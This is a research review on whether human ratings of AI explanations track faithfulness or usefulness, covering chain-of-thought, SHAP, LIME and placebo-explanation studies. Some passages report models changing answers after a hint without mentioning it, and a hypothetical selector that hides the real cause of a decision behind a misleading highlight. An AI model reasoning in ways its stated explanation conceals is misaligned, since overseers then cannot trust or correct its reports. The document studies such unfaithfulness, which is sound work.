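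Shen and colleagues accept that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning, but they argue that unfaithful explanations tend to leave visible signs, which the experts looked for. The most common sign was a skipped step (24% of cases), followed by a one-sided selection of reasons (20%). The experts first worked separately, then discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, and discarded those they couldn't resolve. This procedure made high final agreement almost inevitable, and Cohen's kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. The experts also never tested their labels on the models.

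Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared the experts' labels with a common removal test. The test deletes each step of a reasoning text in turn and averages how much the probability of the final answer changes. A high score means that the answer depends on many of the steps, which is supposed to indicate faithfulness. Given one text that the experts called faithful and one that they called unfaithful, the test scored the faithful one higher only 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

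Either the test or the experts could be wrong. Angdembay and colleagues mainly blame the test. A model that can solve a problem will often recover from a missing step, so the test gives its genuine reasoning a low score. Any gap may throw off a model that is justifying an answer it already has. To check this without human labels, they took problems that a model had got wrong, hinted at the correct answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. The test again scored these texts higher than genuine solutions. But as Angdembay and colleagues note, the genuine solutions came from problems the models could already solve, where a missing step should matter little. The experiment supports their account of why the test fails, but it doesn't show that the experts were right.

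There is also reason to doubt the experts. Their labels depended heavily on whether the model's answer was correct:

| Model's answer | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong | 281 | 233 | 45% |

Models may really reason less faithfully when they get things wrong. But the experts could probably see which answers were wrong, and a reader who knows that an answer is wrong will look harder for a skipped step. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that ordinary readers who agreed with a model's verdict on a moral scenario often missed errors that researchers had planted in its reasoning. That experiment was about faulty rather than unfaithful reasoning, but an expert looking for gaps in an argument could easily miss them for the same reason.

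Jacovi and Goldberg warn against judging an explanation's faithfulness by what the model should have done, because an explanation of a wrong answer can be just as faithful as an explanation of a right one.

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, predicted the experts' labels much better than the removal test did, ranking 78% of such pairs in the same order as the experts without seeing the correct answers. So the labels aren't arbitrary. But both GPT-4o-mini and the experts were looking for signs of bad reasoning in the text, so they could be reacting to how sound it looks. Sun describes validating faithfulness measures as an open problem. The disagreement between the experts' labels and the removal test is an example, because there is no third measure that everyone trusts to settle it.

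### What people fall back on

Someone who can't see what a model relied on will probably fall back on their own reading of the input. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence of how good a guide that is for code. The researchers used recordings of the eye movements of 27 programmers summarising Java methods (functions). For 68 of these methods, they compared how long and how often the programmers looked at each piece of code with SHAP's estimate of how much that piece influenced the summaries of six models, including GPT-4.

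For any one model, the SHAP scores had a statistically significant correlation with the programmers' attention in at most 22% of the methods. Most of these correlations were close to either 0.5 or −0.5, so in some methods the model seemed to rely most on the code that programmers looked at the least. But the models had significant correlations with one another in 85% of the methods. They relied more than the programmers did on comments, return values and assignments, and less on calls to other methods.

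Li and colleagues offer several explanations. SHAP may be a poor way to measure what these models rely on, or the models may summarise code differently from people. The strong agreement between models doesn't show which is right, because it could reflect a real similarity between them or a quirk of SHAP, which produced all the scores. Eye movements are also an imperfect measure. A programmer may stare at a line because it is hard to read and then leave it out of the summary.

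The study also didn't ask anyone to judge an explanation. It is relevant to Jacovi and Goldberg's point that people who can't see the model's workings judge explanations by something else. If the FeatureSHAP respondents compared the highlights with what they would have read closely, their standard had little to do with SHAP-style scores, at least for these models. The finding fits the mismatch Kou and colleagues found when programmers marked important words in task descriptions.

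In a small experiment for the master's thesis *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) asked people directly for faithfulness ratings and compared them with a supposed correct answer. Eight people rated 100 decisions about whether a text was hate speech, each shown in four versions: the output of BERT, an older language model, with no explanation; an explanation by a GPT model; a GPT explanation based on BERT's verdict; and a GPT explanation that also used SHAP scores. They rated each version's plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness on five-point scales, for 9,600 ratings in all.

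The correlation between rated and "ground-truth" faithfulness was below 0.03, or practically zero. This is weaker support for Jacovi and Goldberg than it seems, because the ground truth came from a dataset in which people had marked the words that justified a label. The thesis therefore compared ratings of faithfulness with a measure of plausibility, a comparison that Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against. The 9,600 ratings also came from only eight people.

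Two other results from the thesis are more informative. Adding SHAP scores raised the faithfulness ratings by about 0.17 points but didn't help people tell which explanations matched the marked words. People also trusted explanations of wrong classifications 96 to 98% as much as explanations of correct ones. Both results suggest that the raters responded to how the explanations read, though I wouldn't put much weight on either without a larger group.

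### People who could check

The best evidence that people can recognise faithful explanations comes from an experiment about imaginary aliens. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave people measurements such as an alien's pulse rate and "glow", along with advice from an "alien researcher" on how much each measurement mattered. The advice was a feature attribution. Nofshin and colleagues had written the mathematical rule that produced the alien's diagnosis or risk score, so they could build explanations that were more or less faithful to it.

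They compared four kinds of explanation. One was as faithful as possible, one was sparse (it gave weight to only two measurements), one was robust (it stayed the same from one alien to the next), and one was both sparse and robust. Of the 287 people recruited, 156 passed a comprehension check. Each of these saw one kind of explanation and did one task: predicting the diagnosis, predicting how a risk score would change if one measurement changed, or deciding whether a doctor had used a forbidden measurement, the glow.

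Everyone saw ten training cases with the correct decisions, then worked through 30 test cases. Afterwards they rated several statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The statement meant to measure faithfulness was that the alien researcher "provides accurate information about how measurements affect alien health". The explanations built to be faithful got the highest ratings.

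The training cases let these people check an explanation against known results, which participants in the reasoning-text experiment could not do. In the glow task, one person who was given sparse explanations caught an unfaithful one this way, growing suspicious of the researcher's advice because "it seems to think Glow was 0 even in the non-compliant examples".

These participants needed explanations but could still judge them, contrary to the claim that people who can judge an explanation don't need one. Ten cases were too few for them to work out the rules, and those who tried usually ended up with wrong ones, such as a supposed healthy range for glow. But the ten cases were enough for them to notice when an explanation was badly wrong.

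However, the conditions made faithfulness unusually easy to judge. The explanations differed greatly in faithfulness. In the glow task, someone who recalculated the doctor's diagnosis from the weights in a faithful explanation would have got it wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 41 to 45% for the other three kinds. Competing methods for explaining a real model may differ much less. The rules were also simple enough to check by hand. In the diagnosis task, 15 people worked out that they could multiply each measurement by its weight and add up the results, which nobody can do with a language model's code. Finally, the cover story never mentioned an AI system, so people were judging advice about aliens, with no expectations about how a model ought to behave.

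The ratings may also partly reflect how useful people found the advice. People gave the faithful explanations high scores on the statement that the advice "narrows the number of measurements I have to look at", which was meant to measure sparsity, even though in the glow task these explanations gave weight to more than nine measurements on average, while the sparse ones gave weight to two. Nofshin and colleagues suspect that people read the statement as a question about whether the advice was useful. If so, they may have read the statement about accuracy in the same way, and given high marks to advice that had helped them get the right answers.

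Ratings for each task could separate the two interpretations, because the most faithful explanations weren't always the most useful. In one task, people had to predict how a risk score would change, and the rule behind it had a steady trend with small ripples on top. The faithful explanations followed the ripples and the robust ones followed the trend. Among the better-performing half of the participants, those with robust explanations did significantly better. If people in this task also rated the robust explanations as more accurate, they were rating usefulness, whereas higher ratings for the faithful ones would mean they could tell the difference. Nofshin and colleagues grouped the published ratings by kind of explanation rather than by task, so the ratings can't show which interpretation is right.

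These experiments support a narrower version of Jacovi and Goldberg's conclusion. People who only read an explanation are poor judges of its faithfulness, and agreement among them doesn't make their judgments much more reliable. People who have also seen how the model behaves can detect at least gross failures, but it is hard to tell from their ratings whether they are judging faithfulness or how useful the advice was. The FeatureSHAP respondents could not rerun the model, so they belong in the first group.

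### Faithful but misread

Human perception still matters, because a reader can draw a false conclusion from a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg make this case in a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), which looks at systems that work in two stages. A "selector" picks some words from a text, and a "predictor" receives only those words and makes a prediction. Researchers usually call the selected words a faithful explanation, since the predictor had no other input.

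Suppose such a system reads this invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The word "Iran" often appeared in negative reviews in the training data, so the selector treats this review as negative. It then passes on only the word "disappointed", because it has learned that this word will make the predictor predict "negative". The highlight accurately shows what the predictor received. But a reader will conclude that the system made an innocent mistake about the word "disappointed", even though changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed the prediction.

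The predictor may not even rely on the meaning of the highlighted words. A selector could learn to highlight the beginning of a text for one verdict and the end for another, and the predictor could learn to infer the verdict from the position. To see whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to guess systems' verdicts from the positions of the highlights, without the words. On film reviews, they guessed correctly 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another, compared with 50% by chance. Nothing in the systems' design prevented the predictors from using the positions, though these results don't prove that they did.

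Jacovi and Goldberg explain these failures with a distinction from social science. Causal attribution is the account of what led to a decision, and a faithful explanation gets this right. Social attribution is the intention that people read into the account. Someone who sees a highlight may assume that the system summarised the text before deciding, or that it decided first and looked for evidence afterwards. If the system did neither, the person will misunderstand the system even though the highlight is correct. They call an explanation "aligned" if it is faithful and the system behaves as people assume.

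Jacovi and Goldberg argue that making explanations more plausible would not solve the problem. People ask for an explanation to understand the decision, and they may need to understand it because it is wrong. An explanation designed to convince them makes that harder. Jacovi and Goldberg instead propose changing the system to fit what readers assume. It would first decide based on the whole text, then select some words, and finally check that those words alone lead to the same decision. Readers would then be right to take the highlighted words as evidence for the decision.

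To find out what readers assume, researchers have to ask them, and it is better to ask what they think the highlighting means than to have them rate its faithfulness. Some respondents to the FeatureSHAP survey answered this question by accident, when they credited the highlighting in their written comments with information it did not contain. Deleting parts of the prompt would not have revealed this misunderstanding, because readers can misread accurate scores.

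## Do usefulness ratings show that an explanation helps?

People who can't judge whether an explanation is faithful might still know whether it helped them. The FeatureSHAP respondents gave the highlights a median usefulness rating of 4 out of 5, and they were describing their own experience, not the inside of a model. But an explanation helps only if people do better with it than they would have done without it, and someone who has just read one can't make that comparison. Researchers can make it by measuring performance both ways. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calls the difference the behavioural value of an explanation:

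behavioural value = average accuracy with the explanation − average accuracy without it

Some experiments measure how accurately people predict a model's output, which researchers call simulatability. Others measure how accurately people do a task with the model's help, such as deciding whether a payment is fraudulent. An explanation may improve one kind of accuracy but not the other.

### Predicting what a model will do

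Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an early test of whether ratings match simulatability. They trained 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 of their predictions about two small neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

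Their "forward" test had four steps:

1. Students studied 16 examples of the model's predictions, without explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the output for the same new inputs again.

In a "counterfactual" test, students saw an input and the model's output, then predicted what the model would do with an edited version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output, then with one. Both tests contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, so students couldn't succeed just by working out the right answer.

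Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the rounds to the explanations. But students also saw everything a second time, and no group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. The table gives the average ratings and the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, with both tests combined.

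| Method | What it shows | Rating (reviews) | Change (reviews) | Rating (income) | Change (income) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for a few influential features | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | A rule under which the output would probably stay the same | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | A similar example | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Decision Boundary | Step-by-step edits that change the output | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
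| Composite | A combination of the other four | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal instead grouped the results by type of test, Prototype explanations raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, which was also significant. Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

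The ratings were a poor guide to these changes in accuracy. On the income data, students rated the Composite explanations second-highest, but the students' accuracy barely changed. LIME was rated highest in both domains but clearly helped in only one.

Hase and Bansal also checked whether students who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict correctly in the counterfactual test. A rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income. These ranges include zero, but also effects as large as most of the gains in the table. The experiment therefore found no evidence that ratings predict performance but, as Hase and Bansal acknowledge, it didn't rule out that they do. The rating question was also about the reasons for an output, so it is closer to perceived faithfulness than to perceived usefulness.

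One of their examples shows why a reasonable-looking explanation may not help. The model classified the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and students had to predict its verdict after several words had changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". Anchor's explanation was that "bittersweet" made a positive verdict likely. That may be a satisfying reason for the original verdict, but it gives no information about a review without the word. The model classified the changed review as negative, and only 7 of 13 students who had seen explanations predicted this.

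Written explanations from language models can also help people predict a model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed participants GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Participants predicted more accurately with the explanation. They also stated their confidence in each prediction but didn't rate the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether ratings would have reflected the gain in accuracy.

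Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, with a wider set of explanations. The stronger model's accuracy rose by about 15 points and the weaker one's by about 30. Because the benefit depended so heavily on which model made the predictions, neither is a safe substitute for human participants. Language models can also bypass the explanations, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out.

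### Making decisions with a model's help

In most jobs, people can see a model's output and have to decide whether to accept it, rather than predict it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared these two tasks in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. Participants saw 24 photographs of food, each with a question about whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI system, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers with either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

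In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 65 people saw the AI's answer and its explanation, then gave their own answer. Everyone saw both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| **Giving their own answer** | | |
| Preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
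| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who gave their own answers preferred explanations that listed ingredients to ones that showed similar plates. They trusted the ingredient lists more and mostly chose them as more helpful (68%), but caught significantly fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that preference doesn't predict performance, but this holds mainly for the questions the AI got wrong, where people most needed the explanation. Average accuracy across all the questions works out nearly the same, at about 74% with similar plates and 73% with ingredients, because the AI was usually right.

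The change in preference between the two experiments is harder to dismiss, since Buçinca and colleagues repeated both and got the same main results. They think mental effort explains the change. People who had to predict the AI's answer had to study the explanations, and they preferred the photographs, which they found less demanding. People giving their own answers could skip the explanation and accept the AI's recommendation, and a list of ingredients may have made the AI seem competent. When 11 other people gave their own answers while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay more attention, 8 preferred the photographs.

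Participants in the FeatureSHAP survey also had to pay attention to the explanations, because their only task was to rate them. A developer with twenty code changes to review may read the highlights less carefully and like them for different reasons.

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) had 136 people answer questions about short texts with the help of an AI system. People who trusted the AI more, were more satisfied with its explanations or found them more helpful tended to do worse. People did best with the lowest-rated explanations, highlights from a method called integrated gradients, though the differences in performance between kinds of explanation were not significant.

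But this AI was wrong half the time, so suspicious people had an advantage. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same suspicion would have led people to give more wrong answers, and the correlation between trust ratings and performance could easily have been positive. The correlation therefore depends partly on how often the AI in the experiment makes mistakes.

### More confidence, but not more accuracy

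Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews in a study aimed at fraud detection. Reviewers saw the details of each case and a model's risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four most influential features, as measured by Shapley values. They decided whether the case was a risk, stated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

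The paper's summary describes a fraud-detection environment with professional analysts, but only 5 of the 37 reviewers were professional fraud analysts. Only one of the five datasets contained fraud cases. The others covered maternal health, income and two kinds of credit. Eighteen reviewers reported knowing a lot about machine learning, and 25 had experience with Shapley explanations, so inexperience alone probably doesn't explain the results.

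Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight ways of calculating Shapley values, which differ in what replaces a missing feature. None reliably improved accuracy, but three clearly raised confidence, multiplying the odds of a more confident answer by about 1.5 to 1.6. The odds of a "clear" rating ranged from 0.57 times the average for the worst version to 1.52 times for the best.

The version that reviewers found clearest also had the highest estimated accuracy, with odds of a correct decision 1.19 times those without an explanation. Given the standard error, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.7. There could still be a modest benefit, perhaps larger for the versions rated clearer, that the study couldn't detect. Clarity did not match faithfulness, at least as measured by perturbation tests, which remove features or add them back. Reviewers found the two versions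 that scored best on these tests confusing.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar result for visual puzzles. People solved 24.6% of the puzzles alone and 53.5 to 60.5% with an AI's prediction. It found no evidence that adding explanations, heatmaps or the AI's estimated probabilities improved on the prediction alone, though participants rated the probabilities as clearer than the explanations.

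*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested highly rated explanations on five tasks, but language models made all 2,730 judgements. The explanations were short texts about forecasts of a household's electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote them from SHAP scores and then took the place of human readers. The quality ratings, 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 in an earlier study, also came from automated grading.

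| Task | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text | Confidence without | Confidence with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how wrong a forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| The same, in the experiment with placebo texts | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Predict how changed inputs affect the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Estimate a forecast's error after studying five others | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
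| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

The last two rows belong to one experiment, and the fall from 30% to 15% is the only significant change in accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the input data so that, for example, past consumption looked low in winter. The texts described how the model had used the corrupted figures, and this description made the forecasts sound sensible. The judges then called more forecasts reliable, whether or not they were reliable.

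The paper's claim about confidence is weaker than its summary suggests. In the first experiment, most of the rise in confidence came from the SHAP scores and accuracy figures, and adding the text made no significant difference. The best evidence comes from the placebo experiment, in which some judges saw a text about a different week's forecast. Real texts raised confidence significantly. Mismatched texts raised it by almost as much (to 3.90), but that increase fell just short of significance. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be even more susceptible to fluent text than the judges were, which is plausible but would need to be tested with human readers.

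### Explanations with nothing in them

A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. If people rate it as highly as an informative one, their ratings can't show that the informative one helped. Shymanski, Brue and Sen tested this in two 2025 papers, using chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* and decisions about when to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, in *Beyond Satisfaction*.

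In both experiments, people practised with an AI assistant and then took a test alone. When someone made a mistake in chess, the assistant recommended a better move. The placebo explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", while the informative one was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", meaning that the pawn attacks both pieces at once. In the pension task, a placebo explanation was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The informative one, "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later", gave a reason people could reuse.

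| Test result | No explanation | Placebo | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Average pension error, in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

People given informative explanations did significantly better than those given placebo explanations in both experiments. Their advantage over people given no explanation was not significant in the chess experiment. In the pension experiment, it was significant for the bonus people earned but not for their average error.

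The satisfaction ratings did not reflect the difference between informative and placebo explanations. In the pension study, with 63 people in each group, an equivalence test showed that satisfaction with the assistant differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. The chess study also found no significant difference, but it was smaller and its performance result is less reliable. Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles because people didn't finish, took too long or made too many mistakes, and a good explanation might have prevented some of those failures.

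Satisfaction isn't the same as usefulness. People also rated the explanations' "explanatory power", using statements such as "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better." In the pension study, informative explanations scored somewhat higher. The difference was not significant, but the scores were not equivalent either, so people may have partly noticed which explanations were helping. In the chess study, informative explanations scored slightly lower, again not significantly.

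### Where ratings and performance agree

In the pension study, people who rated the explanations' power more highly made smaller errors on the test (a correlation of −0.32), as did people who were more satisfied with the practice section (−0.39). These correlations are moderate, with the ratings accounting for about 10% and 15% of the variation in people's errors. But people gave their ratings after the test, which had shown them their error and bonus after each scenario. Someone who had just earned a large bonus may have concluded that the explanations were good. Shymanski and colleagues take a similar view, since the ratings followed people's own success more closely than the kind of explanation they had received.

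The nutrition experiment is a better example of ratings agreeing with performance. People who saw explanations rated the AI more helpful than people who saw only its recommendations (3.78 against 3.26 out of 5) and answered more questions correctly (74% against 68%). But people missed more of the AI's mistakes with the kind of explanation they rated higher. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, LIME on the income data had both the highest rating and the largest gain.

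People who say that explanations help may also be right more often than these experiments suggest. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, found that AI assistance improved people's performance more when it came with an explanation. But such experiments also differ in other ways, so the explanations may not have caused the larger improvement.

An explanation may also contain helpful information that people fail to use. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyses two experiments, on spotting deceptive texts and on judging whether reviews were positive, and estimates that using the explanations well could have improved accuracy by about 10 to 15% over the AI's prediction alone. Someone who calls an explanation informative may therefore be right about what it contains, even if their own decisions don't improve.

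Ratings are a more direct measure of whether people will use a tool than of whether it helps them. Scores on Davis's questionnaire for perceived usefulness, for example, were closely related to how much people expected to use a system. Buçinca and colleagues likewise suggest that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI's explanations and follow its advice. Ratings can also reveal that an explanation is confusing or takes too much effort to read. They are worth collecting because an explanation that developers ignore can't improve their work. But if an explanation raises confidence without improving decisions, getting more people to use it could do harm.

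### Useful and entirely unfaithful

An unfaithful explanation can help a lot, as a hypothetical system described by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. The system highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the model sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets 75 out of 100 right. Someone who always accepts its answer will also get 75 right. If they reverse the answer only when punctuation is highlighted, they will get all 100 right.

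These highlights have a behavioural value of 25 percentage points, and a user who gave them full marks for usefulness would be correct. But they are a false account of the model, because the system chose the highlighted words at random. Deleting those words would generally affect the verdict no more than deleting others.

The example is extreme, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any correlation between how plausible an explanation looks and whether the model is right will improve people's performance. That is slightly too strong. Suppose that, out of 100 verdicts, the highlights look sensible for 80% of the model's 75 correct ones and 40% of its 25 wrong ones. Then 30 verdicts will have odd-looking highlights, and 15 of those will be correct. Reversing all 30 would still leave the user with 75 right. The highlights would help only if the user could check the 30 doubtful reviews in some other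 way, such as by reading them carefully. Many real tasks allow this, so the problem is still realistic.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using people's performance on a task as evidence of faithfulness. Their random highlights indirectly signal the model's confidence, so a plain warning would work just as well for someone who only wants to know when to trust the model. But a developer trying to find out why the model misjudged a review would learn nothing from the highlighted punctuation.

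## Do developers and researchers judge explanations better than other people?

Survey designers often recruit developers and researchers because they assume that expertise makes ratings more informative. Vitale and colleagues, for example, write that their selection criteria for the FeatureSHAP survey made the feedback informed and reliable. Whether it did depends on what the respondents were experts in, because knowledge of code, of machine learning and of a particular model each helps with different judgments.

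### Three kinds of expertise

Task expertise is knowledge of the work the model does, such as reading Python. It lets a person judge whether a code summary is correct and which lines a good summary should draw on. It can occasionally expose an unfaithful explanation too. Suppose a summary mentions a 30-second timeout, only one line of the function contains the number 30, and the explanation doesn't highlight that line. A developer would be right to suspect the explanation, although the model may have guessed a common default without using the line. But usually several lines could have led to the same output, and then a developer knows only which of them should matter, not which ones the model used.

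People with machine-learning expertise know how models and explanation methods work in general, but not what a model did with a particular prompt. They know that models pick up meaningless patterns, so they may be slower to dismiss an explanation that highlights something odd. They may also know where a method tends to fail. For example, if a prompt repeats a requirement, they may suspect that deleting one part at a time has hidden the requirement's importance.

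Model expertise is knowledge of a particular model, gained by building it or by watching how it responds to many inputs. An engineer who knows that a system strips comments out of code before the model receives it can reject any explanation that highlights a comment, without running a test. Nofshin and colleagues' experiment with imaginary aliens gave participants a little of this expertise through ten training cases, enough to expose gross failures. The FeatureSHAP survey required familiarity with AI coding tools, but not with GPT-4.1-nano.

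### Data scientists and scrambled explanations

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested how well machine-learning expertise protects people from bad explanations. They first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, such as missing values and duplicated categories. They then planted these problems in US census data and trained models on it to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Finally, they watched 11 data scientists explore a model with an explanation tool.

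Only four of the 11 data scientists noticed a problem with age, and only one noticed the duplicated job categories. Yet on average they rated their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0 out of 7. One commented on the jump at age 38: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The explanation correctly showed a pattern the model had learned, but the data scientist didn't ask why 38-year-olds would earn so much.

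Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, this time showing some of them false explanations. Each respondent used one of two tools. One drew charts of a generalised additive model, a simple model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, and the other showed SHAP scores for a more complex model. For 97 respondents, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least influential features appeared to be the most important and vice versa.

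Scrambling the explanations did not significantly change how confident respondents were that the explanations were reasonable, nor did it make them significantly more likely to mention suspicions about the tools. It did make them less confident that the model was reasonable, even though the models were the same and only the explanations had changed. Respondents apparently took a false explanation for a true account of a strange model, which is understandable because real models do learn strange patterns. Asking whether an explanation is reasonable isn't quite the same as asking whether it is faithful, but a scrambled explanation should do badly on both.

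Respondents with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately. They were also less confident that the explanations and the models were reasonable. These correlations, −0.17 and −0.27, account for only about 3% and 7% of the variation in the ratings, although the paper calls them strong.

The correlations also combine the genuine and scrambled explanations, so they show only that experienced people were more critical overall, not that they were better at spotting the scrambled ones. If novices rated every explanation 5 and experts rated every one 3, the experts would be harsher, but their ratings would be no more informative. Individual responses were mixed. The jump in age worried a respondent with two months' experience, while one with four years' experience saw scrambled charts and reported no "red flags".

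Many respondents didn't understand what they were rating. About half couldn't say what the scores on the charts represented, and only 5.6% described them accurately for explanations of single predictions. People's confidence in their own understanding predicted fairly well how accurately they read the charts (a correlation of 0.49), so it would be worth asking about in other surveys. Simpler explanations may not solve the problem. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that people were more likely to misinterpret highly comprehensible explanations, and that they were overconfident when they inferred information the explanations didn't contain.

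### When experts know the right answer

People with task expertise can also judge an explanation by whether it agrees with what they know. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* tested how much weight people give this agreement when they also have a faithfulness score. The researchers asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine advising an organisation on whether to use various image classifiers. For each classifier, participants saw an image, a highlight and a score close to 0 or 1. The score was supposed to be the share of similar inputs for which the explanation predicted roughly the same output as the model.

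The classifiers were imaginary, and the researchers drew the highlights themselves, over either a relevant or an irrelevant part of the image. Participants answered on a scale from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it). Only the doctors could read the chest X-rays. The researchers reversed this for butterfly pictures by teaching only the students to tell males from females. The table shows how much each change raised trust, with asterisks marking statistically significant results.

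| Group | Relevant highlight, high score | Relevant highlight, low score | High score, relevant highlight | High score, irrelevant highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | *Effect of relevance* | *Effect of relevance* | *Effect of the score* | *Effect of the score* |
| Doctors, X-rays (experts) | +1.81* | +1.11* | +0.82 | +0.11 |
| Students, butterflies (experts) | +1.50* | +1.05* | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| Students, X-rays (laypeople) | +0.23 | 0.00 | +0.32 | +0.09 |
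| Doctors, butterflies (laypeople) | −0.10 | +0.25 | +0.45 | +0.80* |

The researchers conclude that experts base their trust on agreement with their knowledge, while laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence about experts is strong. Even when the faithfulness score was close to zero, meaning the highlight revealed almost nothing about the model, doctors trusted the model 1.11 points more if the highlight covered the relevant part of the X-ray. The students largely ignored relevance in the X-rays, but after a short lesson they responded to highlights on butterflies much as the doctors had to those on X-rays. So even a little task expertise can change what people rely on.

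The evidence about laypeople is much weaker, because only one of the four effects of the score was significant. With X-rays, the doctors' trust actually rose more with the score than the students' did, though neither increase was significant. (The paper gives its significance threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by its 36 tests is about 0.0014, which is the threshold its asterisks follow.)

Since participants received the faithfulness score, the study can't show whether either group could have detected an unfaithful explanation without it. It does suggest that developers who rate highlights on code will rely heavily on their own judgment of which lines are important, especially as they usually have no score. Familiarity with a task affects other ratings too. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 people explanations of a model that recognised handwritten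 digits. The participants' ratings of correctness and helpfulness differed considerably between familiar numerals and those of Kannada, a language of southern India.

### When two methods disagree

Practitioners often have to choose between explanations, because different methods can give different accounts of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. Most of them looked at the top five to ten features, so the researchers defined a measure of agreement based on the top k:

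feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

If two methods each list five features and have three in common, their agreement is 0.6. A stricter measure counts only features that have the same position in both lists. For a neural network that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on the stricter measure when comparing their top 11 words. But in one test on images, LIME and a version of SHAP shared about 95% of their top features.

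The researchers then showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, pairs of explanations of a model that predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. When the explanations disagreed, participants said which they would rely on and why. The most common reasons were that one method was better in principle or more recent (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition better (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables (23%).

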